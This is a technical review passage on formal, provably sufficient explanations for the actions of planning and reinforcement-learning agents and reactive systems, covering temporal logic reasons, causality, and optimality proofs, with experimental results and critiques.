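### Four planning domains

To test the algorithm, Selvey and colleagues trained Action Schema Networks, neural networks built for planning, on four standard domains. They tried to explain only the runs in which the policy reached its goal within 150 steps, and allowed three hours per run (four for Gripper).

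| Domain | Problems | Policy reached the goal | Of those, explained in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack 2 to 10 blocks | 90 | 71% | All |
| Gripper: a robot moves 1 to 15 balls between two rooms | 15 | 100% | 93% |
| n-puzzle: slide tiles on a 2 × 2 grid | 11 | 100% | All |
| Parking: rearrange 2 cars among 2 to 4 kerbs | 22 | 55% | All |

The coverage looks better than it is because the problems are so small. One, for example, is a sliding puzzle with only three tiles. Selvey and colleagues wanted to try larger puzzles and car parks, but they could not train sparse networks (with most connections pruned away) to solve them, and ordinary networks were too big for the solver. They also left ten problems out of the results on size and speed because the solver's arithmetic became unreliable.

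Most of the Gripper reasons contained a quarter of the input facts, mainly the positions of the balls and the robot. Reasons in the other domains were also smaller than the input. These fractions depend a good deal on how the problem is written, though. The puzzle's input, for example, lists which squares are next to each other. These facts never change, so no reason needs them, but including them makes each reason a smaller fraction of the input.

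The gain in speed is more convincing. The naive algorithm took 5 to 10 times as long, and it failed on Gripper problems with more than four balls and on the largest Blocksworld problems. The step-by-step algorithm handled Gripper plans of up to 41 actions, using up to 1,442 solver calls. It spent most of its running time on those calls, which tended to get harder as it freed more variables.

The order of deletion mattered less than it had for images. Selvey and colleagues compared freeing the least influential variables first with freeing the most influential first. Except in Parking, the order made only a modest difference to the size of the reason or the time taken.

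### Reasons from every state on the way

In classical planning, the starting state and the actions determine every later state, so facts about the starting state are enough to fix the whole sequence of actions. But when a robot relies on sensors, its obstacle sensor might give any of several readings after it moves one square, depending on walls it hasn't yet detected. There may be no set of facts about the first state that settles what the robot does in the sixth.

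*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* therefore lets a reason draw on every state in the run. Suppose an agent passes through states s₁, …, s_k and takes actions a₁, …, a_k. A *k-step explanation* is a list of feature sets E = (E₁, …, E_k), one for each state, some of which may be empty. E is sufficient if the following holds for all possible states x₁, …, x_k:

if each xᵢ₊₁ can follow xᵢ when the policy acts, and each xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ, then π(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i.

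"Minimal" and "minimum" keep their earlier meanings, applied to the features of all the steps together.

Joining together a minimal reason for each step gives a sufficient reason for the whole sequence, since each step's reason guarantees its action, but the result may not be minimal. The paper gives an example of a small network with three yes-or-no inputs, in which fixing the third input is enough to guarantee the action. The agent takes two steps, and the third input never changes in this environment. Explaining each step separately gives ({third}, {third}), but ({third}, ∅) is also sufficient, because fixing the third input at the first step already fixes it at the second.

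The same waste occurs on a larger scale when a robot moves toward a stationary target. If the target's position matters at ten steps, explaining each step separately means stating that position ten times.

In this example, the third input can't change, so fixing it at the second step also fixes it at the first, which makes (∅, {third}) another minimal explanation. A fact about a state the agent had not yet reached then counts as a complete reason for its first action. The logic is sound because sufficiency is a relation between facts that doesn't depend on their order in time, but the result is not a plausible account of what led the agent to act.

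### Four ways to compute them

The paper compares four methods. The *one-shot* method resembles the naive planning algorithm. It unrolls the network k times into one large network and explains the result as if it were a classifier. The *independent* method explains each step separately and joins the explanations.

The *incremental* method starts with every feature of every state held fixed. It deletes the features it can from the first state, then from the second, and so on. Without Lemma 1, this would require many copies of the network. Let E be a k-step explanation that still fixes every feature of every state after step i. By Lemma 1, removing features from Eᵢ can't change the first i − 1 actions, and can't change any later action unless it also changes aᵢ.

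The features kept in the earlier states still guarantee the earlier actions. If aᵢ also stays the same, the agent moves into states whose features are all fixed, so its later actions stay the same too. Testing a deletion at step i therefore requires checking only aᵢ, using one copy of the network and the rules for moving between the first i states.

The incremental method can still keep a redundant fact if the environment's rules allow inferences backwards in time. The paper's argument for minimality does not cover this case. Suppose an agent looks for a receipt when a customer has paid and no receipt is on file, and issues a refund once a receipt is on file. If only customers who had already paid can have receipts, then "receipt on file" at step 2 guarantees "paid" at step 1. The incremental method keeps both facts because it tests "paid" against the first action alone, without using what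 the second state implies about the first.

The *reversed* method collects contrastive sets for the whole run and uses the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations to turn them into a minimum explanation. Small changes often alter a network's output, so small contrastive sets are usually easy to find at a single step. The method then works backwards to see whether the agent could have arrived in the altered state. There are three possibilities:

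- The change is possible with all the earlier states as they were, so the set counts as it stands.
- The change is possible only if features of earlier states change too, so the method adds those features to the set.
- The change is impossible given the earlier actions and the environment's rules, so the method discards the set.

### Results on a grid and a robot

The main experiment uses GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a target. Each state has eight features: two coordinates for the agent, two for the target and four obstacle sensors. The 931 cases to explain are all the opening stretches of 100 runs, each 6 to 14 steps long. The averages below cover only the cases that each method finished in time.

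| Goal | Method | Average time (seconds) | Average size | Cases finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One-shot | 304 | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal | Independent | 1 | 34 | 99.9% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Minimum | One-shot | 405 | 14 | 29.8% |
| Minimum | Independent | 4 | 35 | 98.3% |
| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% |
| Minimum | Reversed | 39 | 7 | 99.7% |

The independent and incremental methods both took about a second and finished nearly every case, but the incremental method's reasons averaged 18 features instead of 34 because it takes account of the links between steps. Aiming for the minimum at each step didn't make the independent method's reasons any shorter, because their extra features come from repeating facts across steps.

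For minimum explanations, only the reversed method both accounted for those links and finished most cases. In one eight-step run, the minimum explanation contained only five of the 64 features: some of the agent's location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

The sizes from the one-shot method are less reliable. Its largest "minimal" explanation had 112 features, which is all eight features at all 14 steps of the longest runs. That can't be minimal, because the target never moves, so fixing its position at one step fixes it at every step. The one-shot minimum explanations are also suspiciously large, with up to 32 features, whereas the reversed method finished almost every case and never needed more than 16. These figures make the one-shot method look worse on size than it probably is, but the case for the newer methods doesn't depend on them.

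The second experiment used TurtleBot, a robot that navigates by laser sensors. The incremental method's speed advantage was much smaller here than on GridWorld, where its large lead may be partly due to GridWorld's simplicity. It averaged 764 seconds for a minimal explanation, against 1,084 for the one-shot method, and both produced explanations of about six features. The reversed method did better, finishing 96.8% of the minimum explanations, compared with 27.1% for the one-shot method.

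The researchers also tried LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score features by their influence on an output. They took as many features from each as the reversed method had used, then checked whether those features were sufficient. For single steps in GridWorld, LIME succeeded 15% of the time and SHAP 2%. For runs of four steps or more, neither ever succeeded in GridWorld, and neither succeeded more than about 2% of the time in TurtleBot. This is a harsh test, because there may be only one or two sufficient sets of the minimum size, and neither method is designed to find them. Still, it shows that a list of influential features is not guaranteed to be sufficient.

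### Bad policies have reasons too

Neither definition mentions a goal or a reward. The full starting state is a sufficient reason for whatever a deterministic planning policy does, and deleting unneeded conditions reduces it to a minimal one. This holds whether the policy is excellent, useless or sabotaged.

Selvey and colleagues point out that their definition also covers a policy that loops forever, if the number of actions n is large enough. The length of the loop times the number of states is sufficient, and a reason for that many actions is a reason for the whole endless sequence. When a sequence ends at the goal, its sufficient reason guarantees that the agent gets there from every matching start, but only because this policy's actions happen to lead there.

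The experiments in *STACHE* suggest that good policies do not have a recognisable type of reason, such as a more robust one. The experiments compare the size of the region in which the action stays the same for a simulated taxi's policy at three stages of training.

| Situation | Policy | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger is at the taxi | Untrained | Drives north into a wall | 9 |
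| Passenger is at the taxi | Fully trained | Picks up the passenger | 3 |
| Passenger is elsewhere | Half-trained | Drives the wrong way | 1 |
| Passenger is elsewhere | Fully trained | Drives the right way | 125 |

In the first situation the worse policy has the larger region, and in the second the better one does. This makes sense because picking someone up is right only where they are standing, while driving south is right from many places. To tell whether a large region is a good sign, one must already know how widely the action should apply. Neither the size of the region nor the length of a sufficient reason shows this.

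Minimal reasons are better at exposing faults. If a fact appears in a minimal reason, some state agrees with all the other facts in the reason but leads the policy to act differently. The solver finds such a state when it determines that the fact cannot be removed. For Yvette, that state is the rainy day at the cash machine. The same check could reveal that a policy gives different advice depending on a person's gender or race, a risk that Selvey and colleagues mention. A fact's presence in a non-minimal reason does not show that the action depends on it, since such a reason may contain any number of unnecessary facts.

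A minimal reason that leaves out the customer's race is weaker evidence than one that includes it, because a sequence can have several minimal reasons and the algorithm returns only one. Another might include race, just as the refund had one reason that included the manager and one that didn't. To rule out a fact's influence, an auditor has to show that it appears in no minimal reason.

The planning algorithm, like deletion for classifiers, may keep a fact only to rule out an impossible state, so a suspicious fact may not indicate a problem with the policy. The auditor should check whether the state the solver found is possible before concluding that the policy is at fault.

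If the reason passes this scrutiny, the auditor knows what the policy responded to and can rely on it to respond the same way again. Judging whether the response was good requires a separate standard, such as a proof that no other action was better.

### When the world is uncertain

Both methods need a model of the environment, and their guarantees depend on that model's accuracy. The planning method requires a symbolic description of every action. The TurtleBot experiment required rules for how each sensor reading changes when the robot acts, and it simplified the task by covering only runs in which every step, except perhaps the last, is a turn. Turning by 30 degrees shifts each laser reading to the next sensor, which is easy to write as a rule, but driving forward changes the readings in ways that depend on the shape of the room.

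When background constraints rule out impossible states, deletion still returns a minimal reason for a single decision, but the step-by-step algorithm for sequences may not. Under these constraints, a partial state no longer describes exactly the states the agent could have reached, so the algorithm may keep a fact only to handle a state that could never have occurred. The naive algorithm still works, but it is slow.

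A better model is not enough when the environment or the policy is random. If actions have random effects, Selvey and colleagues suggest following every branch that has some probability of occurring and checking the policy's decision on each. If the policy chooses at random, they suggest requiring the whole probability distribution over actions to stay the same. This test is strict because a fact that moves one action's probability from 0.70 to 0.71 would have to stay in the reason. They did not implement either idea. The k-step definition can handle an environment with several possible next states by fixing some of what actually happened, such as the sensor reading at step six, but the complete reason is then available only after the run, even if the policy is deterministic.

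Later work has dealt with chance mostly by changing what the reason guarantees. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, keep the policy deterministic but let the environment respond at random. They start from something true at the end of a run and work backwards:

1. Look at the last few actions. Score each by how much it raised the probability of the final condition, compared with the average of the alternatives, and pick the highest.
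2. Take the state in which the agent chose that action, and find the minimal sets of facts that make the condition at least as likely as it was in that state.
3. Treat those facts as the new condition, and repeat with the actions before it.

In one example, Bob works, shops, watches television, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and ends the day not hungry. The most important recent action is eating. The facts that mattered when he ate were that he was hungry and that the fridge was full, and the action that best explains those facts is shopping. The explanation for why Bob is not hungry is therefore that he went shopping and then ate.

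Their sets of facts are δ-sufficient reasons for an outcome having a good enough chance of occurring. They don't guarantee that Bob would do the same things again. Another practical weakness is that a single state can have exponentially many such sets. Using only one set saves time, but Saulières and colleagues found that it often made the new condition too specific.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) deals directly with random policies by measuring how much each feature of a state influences the probability of each action, for example how a robot's horizontal position affects its chance of turning left. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among everything that contributed to it. This suits an agent that samples its actions, but it doesn't guarantee which action the agent will take, because a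 feature with a large share of the credit may still leave many actions possible.

### The size of the network

The GridWorld policies have two layers of eight neurons each, and the TurtleBot policies have two layers of 32. These networks are useful for testing a definition, but they are far smaller than the ones current agents use.

Progress on larger networks has come from work on single outputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduced the time needed to find a provable reason by 36% to 56% on three sets of images. On its traffic-sign images, finding a reason still took nearly three hours on average (10,235 seconds), compared with six and a half hours when every check used the full network. If each step of a policy that read such images took as long to explain, a ten-step run would take more than a day, even if each step were checked separately.

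A separate line of research looks for shorter reasons. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses probabilistic reasons, again for single decisions. Applying that relaxation to a sequence would need some care, because if each of ten actions has a 95% chance of staying the same, the chance that all ten do could be as low as 50%.

Another approach drops the requirement that the actions be the same. Two runs may differ in unimportant steps and still both deliver the refund, which may be all an auditor cares about. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* takes this approach and examines which events guarantee a property of the whole run, such as a request eventually getting an answer.

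## Conditions that guarantee an outcome over time

A sufficient reason for an outcome doesn't have to determine the agent's actions, but finding one requires a precise way to describe whole runs of the system and a model of how it responds to its surroundings.

Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software, model such systems as *reactive systems*, which run without a fixed end. At each time step, a reactive system reads inputs, produces outputs and moves to a new state. In a deterministic one, the current state and inputs determine the outputs and the next state, so the sequence of inputs determines the whole run. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe extend sufficient reasons to deterministic reactive systems. The facts are the inputs at each time step, and the guaranteed result is a property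 of the infinite run.

They write these properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| next p | p holds at the following step |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
| always p | p holds now and at every later step |

The operators can be combined. "Always (request implies eventually grant)" means every request gets a grant sooner or later. "Always eventually grant" means there are infinitely many grants, because at any point in the run another is still to come.

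### A biased arbiter

An arbiter is a program that decides which user may use a shared resource. The arbiter in Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's main example grants every request from user 1, but grants user 2's requests only if user 1 has never made one. In the run to be explained, both users make a request at every step, and user 1 gets every grant.

The facts in a reason are now *events*, meaning inputs at particular times, and the cases that vary are the system's possible runs. User 1's request at time 0 is by itself a sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access, because after it the arbiter will not grant user 2 anything, even if user 1 never comes back and user 2 keeps asking forever. In this run the request is also a necessary fact, since without it user 2's own request at time 0 would have succeeded. The reason reveals a serious design fault, since one request can permanently lock out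 the other user.

A reason that guaranteed the same sequence of grants would have to include infinitely many of user 1's requests, because user 1 gets a grant at every step.

An outcome can also have infinitely many minimal reasons. In the same run, each of user 1's requests is a minimal sufficient reason for "user 1 eventually gets access". A single minimal reason can also be infinite. In one benchmark, a user never gets a grant because another user makes a request at every even time step, and leaving out any one of those requests would break the guarantee. This infinite set of time steps is still easy to write down as a repeating pattern.

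### When no minimal reason exists

A more demanding outcome on the same run is that user 1 gets access infinitely often. No finite set of requests guarantees this, because user 1 might stop asking after the last of them. Any infinite set of user 1's requests guarantees it, but removing one request still leaves an infinite set. Every sufficient reason therefore contains a smaller one, so none is minimal.

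Greedy deletion fails here. It could free user 1's request at time 0, then the one at time 1, and so on, with every deletion passing the check, but if it freed them all, no request would remain to guarantee the outcome. This can't happen with finitely many features, because the procedure reaches a last feature and the remaining set has passed the final check.

The problem affects ordinary requirements. "The system keeps making backups" has the same form as "user 1 keeps getting access".

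### Reasons that are temporal properties

The natural explanation for why user 1 keeps getting access is that user 1 keeps asking, rather than a list of requests. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe allow such explanations by defining a *temporal sufficient reason* as a property of the input sequence that holds in the actual run and guarantees the outcome in every run where it holds. "User 1 makes infinitely many requests" qualifies, although no minimal set of events does.

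For "user 1 eventually gets access", there are several temporal reasons in the arbiter's run:

- User 1 makes a request at every step.
- User 1 makes infinitely many requests.
- User 1 makes a request at time 0.
- User 1 makes at least one request.

The last is the weakest, meaning it covers the most runs. Weakness replaces minimality here because dropping a fact from an ordinary reason also makes it cover more runs.

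Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that there is always exactly one weakest temporal reason. They construct it as follows:

1. Turn the outcome's formula into an automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly those infinite sequences on which the formula holds.
2. Combine the automaton with the system, keeping only the system's runs that have the outcome.
3. Erase the outputs from those runs and keep the inputs.

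This leaves the set of all input sequences that lead to the outcome. The set is sufficient because each input sequence produces only one run. It is the weakest sufficient property because every sufficient property contains only sequences that lead to the outcome, and this set contains all of them.

The proof works only if the system is deterministic. If the same inputs could produce several runs, step 3 would keep inputs that only sometimes lead to the outcome. An agent that samples its output from a language model is not deterministic in this sense, unless its random draws count as inputs.

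The weakest reason may also be impossible to write in LTL. One of the paper's example systems ignores its input at odd time steps, so the weakest reason for its output staying on is that the input is on at every even step. LTL cannot express this condition but a small automaton can, so a user may get an automaton instead of a readable formula. To compare their results with another tool's, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe translated automata into formulas by hand.

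### How much computation this takes

The table gives the difficulty in terms of the size of the outcome's formula.

| Task | Reason is a set of events | Reason is a temporal property |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a reason is sufficient | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a minimal set, or the weakest property | At most triply exponential | Exponential |

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most researchers believe they are harder than the coNP-complete checks for neural networks. But deciding whether an LTL formula holds on every run of a system is also PSPACE-complete, and engineers routinely use software to do this when verifying systems. Checking a reason is the same kind of query, with the added assumption that the run agrees with the actual one on the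 chosen events.

Checking whether a set of events is minimal is harder. The paper's introduction lists all the checking problems as PSPACE-complete, but its proofs establish only PSPACE-hardness and a doubly exponential upper bound for minimal sets. Finding the weakest property is easier than finding a minimal set because it doesn't require comparing candidates. The construction is exponential only because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and outcomes such as "user 2 never gets access" have short formulas.

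The prototype handled eleven small benchmarks. It checked each temporal reason in under a second, found each weakest one in about 12 or 13 milliseconds, and found minimal sets of events in 1 to 7 seconds. These times are encouraging, but the automata the prototype produced had at most four states, and Frenkel and Rutman Moshe wrote each system, run and outcome directly into the test code. One result also looks wrong. In a benchmark where the empty set is a sufficient reason, every input leads to the outcome, so the weakest temporal reason should be "true", but the paper lists "a never holds", where a is an input. The mistake may have come from the translation by hand.

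*Operational causality* (2022) uses an approach that requires less computation. It defines necessary and sufficient causes as sets of states in a model of the system and grades how good each cause is. Its methods find optimal causes in polynomial time.

### The same reason for every run

The drawback of guaranteeing that a best reason exists is that every run with the same outcome gets the same weakest reason, because the set of all input sequences that lead to that outcome does not depend on which of them occurred. In the refund example, the corresponding construction would return the whole rule, "(duplicate AND eligible) OR approved", for every permitted refund. A customer whose refund was permitted because a manager approved it would get the same answer as one whose charge was an eligible duplicate.

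For example, suppose the arbiter never grants access without a request. The weakest reason for user 2 never getting access is that user 2 makes no request before user 1's first, and none at all if user 1 never makes one. This reason covers both the run in which user 1 shuts user 2 out at time 0 and a run in which nobody makes a request, although user 2 has a grievance only in the first.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe acknowledge that the weakest reason does not depend on the run, and let users choose between specific events and general properties. A temporal reason need not be the weakest, but then another criterion has to determine which one to report. The strongest temporal sufficient reason is the complete input sequence of the actual run, while the weakest allows any inputs that lead to the outcome. Neither explains much, and every other temporal reason lies between them.

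### Nearest runs without the outcome

One way to choose a reason specific to the run is to ask what small changes would have prevented the outcome. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe define a minimal contrastive explanation as a nearest run without the outcome. They compare runs by the set of events on which each differs from the actual run. A run without the outcome is nearest if no other such run differs on only part of its set.

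Removing user 1's request at time 0 is enough to give user 2 access at some point. To prevent user 1 from ever getting access, all of user 1's requests must be removed. There are infinitely many of them, but leaving any one in place would give user 1 access.

Nearest runs don't always exist either. *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an arbiter that grants access only on request. The outcome is that user 1 gets access infinitely often. In a run without this outcome, user 1 makes only finitely many requests. Adding one more request brings that run closer to the actual one without restoring the outcome, so there is always a nearer run.

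Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that every nearest run changes at least one event from each minimal sufficient reason, but they conclude that the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations fails for reactive systems because the outcome depends on the system as well as the formula. Their explanation for the failure is doubtful, because a deterministic system and the formula together define a single function from inputs to "yes" or "no", so the two-step proof from the refund example still applies. The duality fails only when restricted to minimal sets, which may not exist on an infinite run.

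Earlier research used closeness to define causes. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) identifies causes as sets of events in runs that break a requirement. Coenen and colleagues replaced the events with temporal properties, adapting Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Roughly, a property of the inputs is a cause if the outcome fails in the nearest runs where the property fails, and no stronger property meets the same condition. To handle cases where no nearest runs exist, they compare only runs in which the property fails in the same way, such as those where user 1's requests stop at the same time. A run that also changes user 2's requests is then farther away than necessary, so it doesn't count.

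Finkbeiner and colleagues later simplified the definition, and Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, build on their version. A run belongs to the cause if it has the outcome and so does every run closer to the actual one. Applied to the biased arbiter, this separates the two runs that the weakest reason treats alike:

| Actual run | Cause of user 2 never getting access |
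|---|---|
| Both users make a request at every step | User 1 makes a request at time 0 |
| Nobody ever makes a request | User 2 never makes a request |

In a deterministic system, a cause of this kind is also a temporal sufficient reason, since every run it covers has the outcome. It may be stronger than the weakest such reason. In one of the prototype's benchmarks, the weakest reason for an error was that input a was on at time 0 or time 1, but CORP, a tool that computes temporal causes, returned only "a at time 0".

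Temporal causes also exclude irrelevant conditions better than sufficient reasons do. Coenen and colleagues describe an arbiter that gives each user access in turn, whether or not anyone has requested it. "User 1 eventually makes a request" is a sufficient reason for user 1 getting access, because user 1 gets access in every run. It is not a cause, because user 1 would have got access without making a request. The weakest sufficient reason is "true", which shows that the arbiter ignores requests.

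This precision can take a lot of computation. Carelli and colleagues prove that the automaton for a cause can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the outcome's description and exponentially with the size of the system. The growth with system size matters more in practice, since the system is usually much larger than the description. The automaton for the weakest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

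### Runs that end

An agent's recorded trajectory is finite, which removes some of these difficulties. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) studies records of a fixed length. Such a record contains finitely many events, so minimal reasons always exist, the duality holds for minimal sets, and greedy deletion works. However, each sufficiency check is coNP-complete.

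In one example, a delivery agent has two obligations: every request must eventually lead to a delivery, and the agent must charge at the step immediately after any low-battery reading. In one two-step record, the agent receives a request at each step and delivers nothing, and its battery is low at the second step. Because the record ends there, the low battery is enough to guarantee a violation, whatever else the record contains. The second request, together with the lack of a delivery at that step, is also a sufficient reason for a violation.

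The low battery is sufficient only because the record ends there. The rule requires charging at the next step, and there is no next step. If the record had continued, the agent might have charged in time, so an auditor who cuts a log at an arbitrary point can create violations. The logic includes a "weak next" operator, which is satisfied when there is no next step. Writing the charging rule with that operator would remove this violation. The requests would still count as unanswered, so the auditor also has to decide how to treat tasks in progress when the log stopped.

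In experiments on six real event logs, Fionda and colleagues tried to list every minimal sufficient reason and contrastive explanation for 3,422 cases, and finished 31% of the cases before time ran out. One case had 1,087 minimal sufficient reasons. Among the finished cases, the median sufficient reason had between four and six events, depending on the log, and the median contrastive explanation had between 12 and 20.

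The method doesn't use a model of the agent or its environment. Every event in the record may vary independently, including the agent's own actions, so the reasons explain why the record meets or breaks the rule, but not whether the agent would do so again under similar conditions. The biased arbiter's reason does support such a prediction, because Frenkel and Rutman Moshe vary only the inputs and let the system determine the rest.

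## Showing that an action is better than its alternatives

An action can guarantee a good outcome and still be a poor choice, because another action might have produced the same outcome sooner or with fewer resources. A justification therefore has to compare the action with the agent's other options. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) counts an explanation as sufficient only if it proves that the recommended action is optimal. Even a useless policy has sufficient reasons for its actions in a weaker sense, but under this definition a suboptimal action has no sufficient explanation, because some alternative has a higher value.

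### Splitting a value into terms

An action value is a single number, which tells a user very little. Khan and colleagues break it up with *occupancy frequencies*. A state's occupancy frequency, λ, is the number of times the agent can expect to visit that state if it takes the action now and follows the optimal policy afterwards. With a discount factor below 1, later visits count for less. The frequency can exceed 1, because the agent may return to the same state. Multiplying each state's frequency by its reward r and adding up the products gives the action's value:

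value = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + …

Each product is a *term*. To avoid millions of terms, the method groups all states that give the same reward and uses one term per group.

A proof that leaves out some terms has to allow for what they might have contained. The method keeps the frequency of an omitted term but replaces its reward with the lowest possible one, r_min. A set of terms E then proves that the action is worth at least

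V(E) = (sum of λᵢrᵢ for the terms in E) + (sum of λⱼr_min for the terms left out)

A set of terms E is sufficient if V(E) is higher than the value of every other action. To find the smallest such set, the algorithm adds terms in decreasing order of λ(r − r_min), the amount each one adds to V(E), until V(E) exceeds the value of the best alternative. Because the terms simply add up, no smaller set is sufficient, so the result is a minimum set, although the paper calls it minimal.

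Suppose the lowest possible reward is 0 and the best action is worth 100, the sum of two terms, 90 and 10. The first term is enough to show that the action is better than an alternative worth 85, because the second term can't be negative, so the action is worth at least 90. Showing that it is better than an alternative worth 95 requires both terms.

Negative rewards make the allowance larger. Suppose the term of 10 comes from two visits to a state with a reward of 5, and the lowest possible reward is −5. Leaving that term out lowers the guaranteed value to 90 + 2 × (−5) = 80, so the first term is no longer enough to show that the action beats the alternative worth 85.

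Because rewards are measured from the lowest one, adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which terms the algorithm selects. A designer debugging a model will therefore see the explanation change only when the model has changed in a way that matters.

Only the rewards in the omitted terms vary in this proof. It treats the visit frequencies and the values of the alternatives as known, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts those numbers.

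### Course advising and handwashing

Khan and colleagues tried the method on two problems. In the first, a program recommends pairs of elective courses to computer science students, who have three terms to pass six electives covering at least three areas. The researchers estimated the chances of each grade from the records of 14,000 students. In the second, a program prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, and the explanations are meant for their carers.

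| | Course advising | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 117.4 million | 207,360 |
| Terms available | 4 | 19 |
| Starting states explained | 182 | 382 |
| Terms needed | 1 (134 states) or 2 (48 states) | 2 to 6 |

The proofs were short, but they were longer when the second-best action was close in value to the best. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best when the proof needed one term, and 81% as much when it needed two.

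The program gives users its explanations as sentences instead of sums. In one, it recommends two courses because they are likely to lead to six completed electives by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program uses this wording whenever the recommended action has the highest frequency but the next highest frequency is more than half as large. The student therefore can't see the value of any alternative, or the difference that the proof depends on.

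The researchers showed each of 37 students three of these explanations and two written by human advisers. In 59% of the 111 ratings, students said they understood the program's explanation without further information, and in 76% they believed it was accurate. They initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned factors missing from the model, such as a student's interests or career plans. When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57% of the students chose the two kinds together, 32% the adviser's alone and 11% the program's alone.

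This is weak evidence that the explanations help people judge advice. The study had no control group, and every computed explanation supported an action that was optimal in the model, so the study couldn't test whether students would notice a bad recommendation. Its most useful finding may be that students kept asking why the recommended action was better than the one they had in mind. In response, the researchers added a feature that gives the same terms for the student's preferred action.

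### Comparing two actions component by component

Explaining why an agent chose one action over a particular alternative requires comparing only those two actions. Erwig, Fern and colleagues point out in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018) that this explanation can be much shorter than one covering every alternative, since an action may be better than each alternative for a different reason. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues developed the approach further in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019).

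The designer first divides the reward into named components, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. The agent learns a separate action value Q_c for each component c and chooses the action with the highest total. To compare actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, one subtracts component by component:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is an advantage of a₁ and a negative one is a disadvantage. In the refund example, looking up the charge first has an advantage of 5 from avoiding mistaken refunds and a disadvantage of 1 from having to do the search. Together they account for the difference between its total of 8 and the alternative's 4.

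The full list is hard to take in when there are a dozen components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues select two smaller sets. Let d be the total size of the disadvantages.

- The first set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d.
- Let v be the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. The second set, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size is greater than v.

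MSX⁺ shows that a₁ is better. MSX⁻ shows why MSX⁺ can't be smaller. Removing any member of MSX⁺ leaves a total of at most v, which the disadvantages in MSX⁻ outweigh. In both cases, taking the largest items first finds a smallest set.

For example, let a₁ have advantages of 4, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 3 and 2.

1. The disadvantages total d = 3 + 2 = 5.
2. The advantage of 4 is too small alone, but 4 + 3 = 7 is greater than 5, so MSX⁺ is {4, 3}.
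3. Without the 3, the sum falls to v = 4.
4. The disadvantage of 3 doesn't exceed 4, but 3 + 2 = 5 does, so MSX⁻ is {3, 2}.

The user can ignore the remaining advantage of 1. If it had been 2, the set {4, 2} would also have outweighed the disadvantages, so the advantage of 3 would have been replaceable. The definition would still have selected {4, 3}, because it breaks ties in favour of the larger sum. MSX⁺ can therefore include a fact that is not necessary.

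These sets tend to be smaller than the earlier kind, even for the same pair of actions, because they don't assume the worst about the terms they leave out. The action is still better if every omitted advantage shrinks to zero, as long as the disadvantages stay at the size the agent predicted. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that this is the right choice because the agent's preference rests on its predictions. That is a good argument if the aim is to explain the preference, but assuming the worst about omitted terms gives a stronger guarantee if the aim is to justify the action.

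Erwig and colleagues tested how small the sets are in a game where an agent collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. The game had nine components, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. One component was enough for the great majority of pairs of actions. In one state, a single fruit gave moving right an advantage of 0.14 over moving left, which outweighed total disadvantages of about 0.12. Showing that moving right was also better than moving up required three fruits, whose combined advantage of 0.22 outweighed disadvantages of 0.20.

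### Variables that are enough to choose well

Terms and components describe future rewards. Someone might instead want to know which facts about the present situation an agent needs in order to choose well. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, define a *sufficient state* as a set of variables that meets two conditions:

1. Once the agent knows these variables, the other variables don't change the expected reward of any action.
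2. Given these variables and the action, their own next values don't depend on the other variables either.

A *minimal sufficient state* is the smallest such set of variables. The paper proves that some optimal policy uses only these variables, and that the set is unique if every action could lead from any state to any other. By contrast, a single refund can have two quite different minimal reasons.

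The second condition covers delayed effects. A variable that doesn't influence the next reward may still matter because it affects a later state. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with hospital records on sepsis that contain 47 variables for each patient. Their method selected three, including two measures of urine output, and its treatment policy had an estimated return of 0.31. A method based only on immediate rewards selected two variables, and its policy scored −0.01. A policy that used all 47 scored −2.34. The researchers estimated these returns from existing records, so they don't show how patients would fare under the policies.

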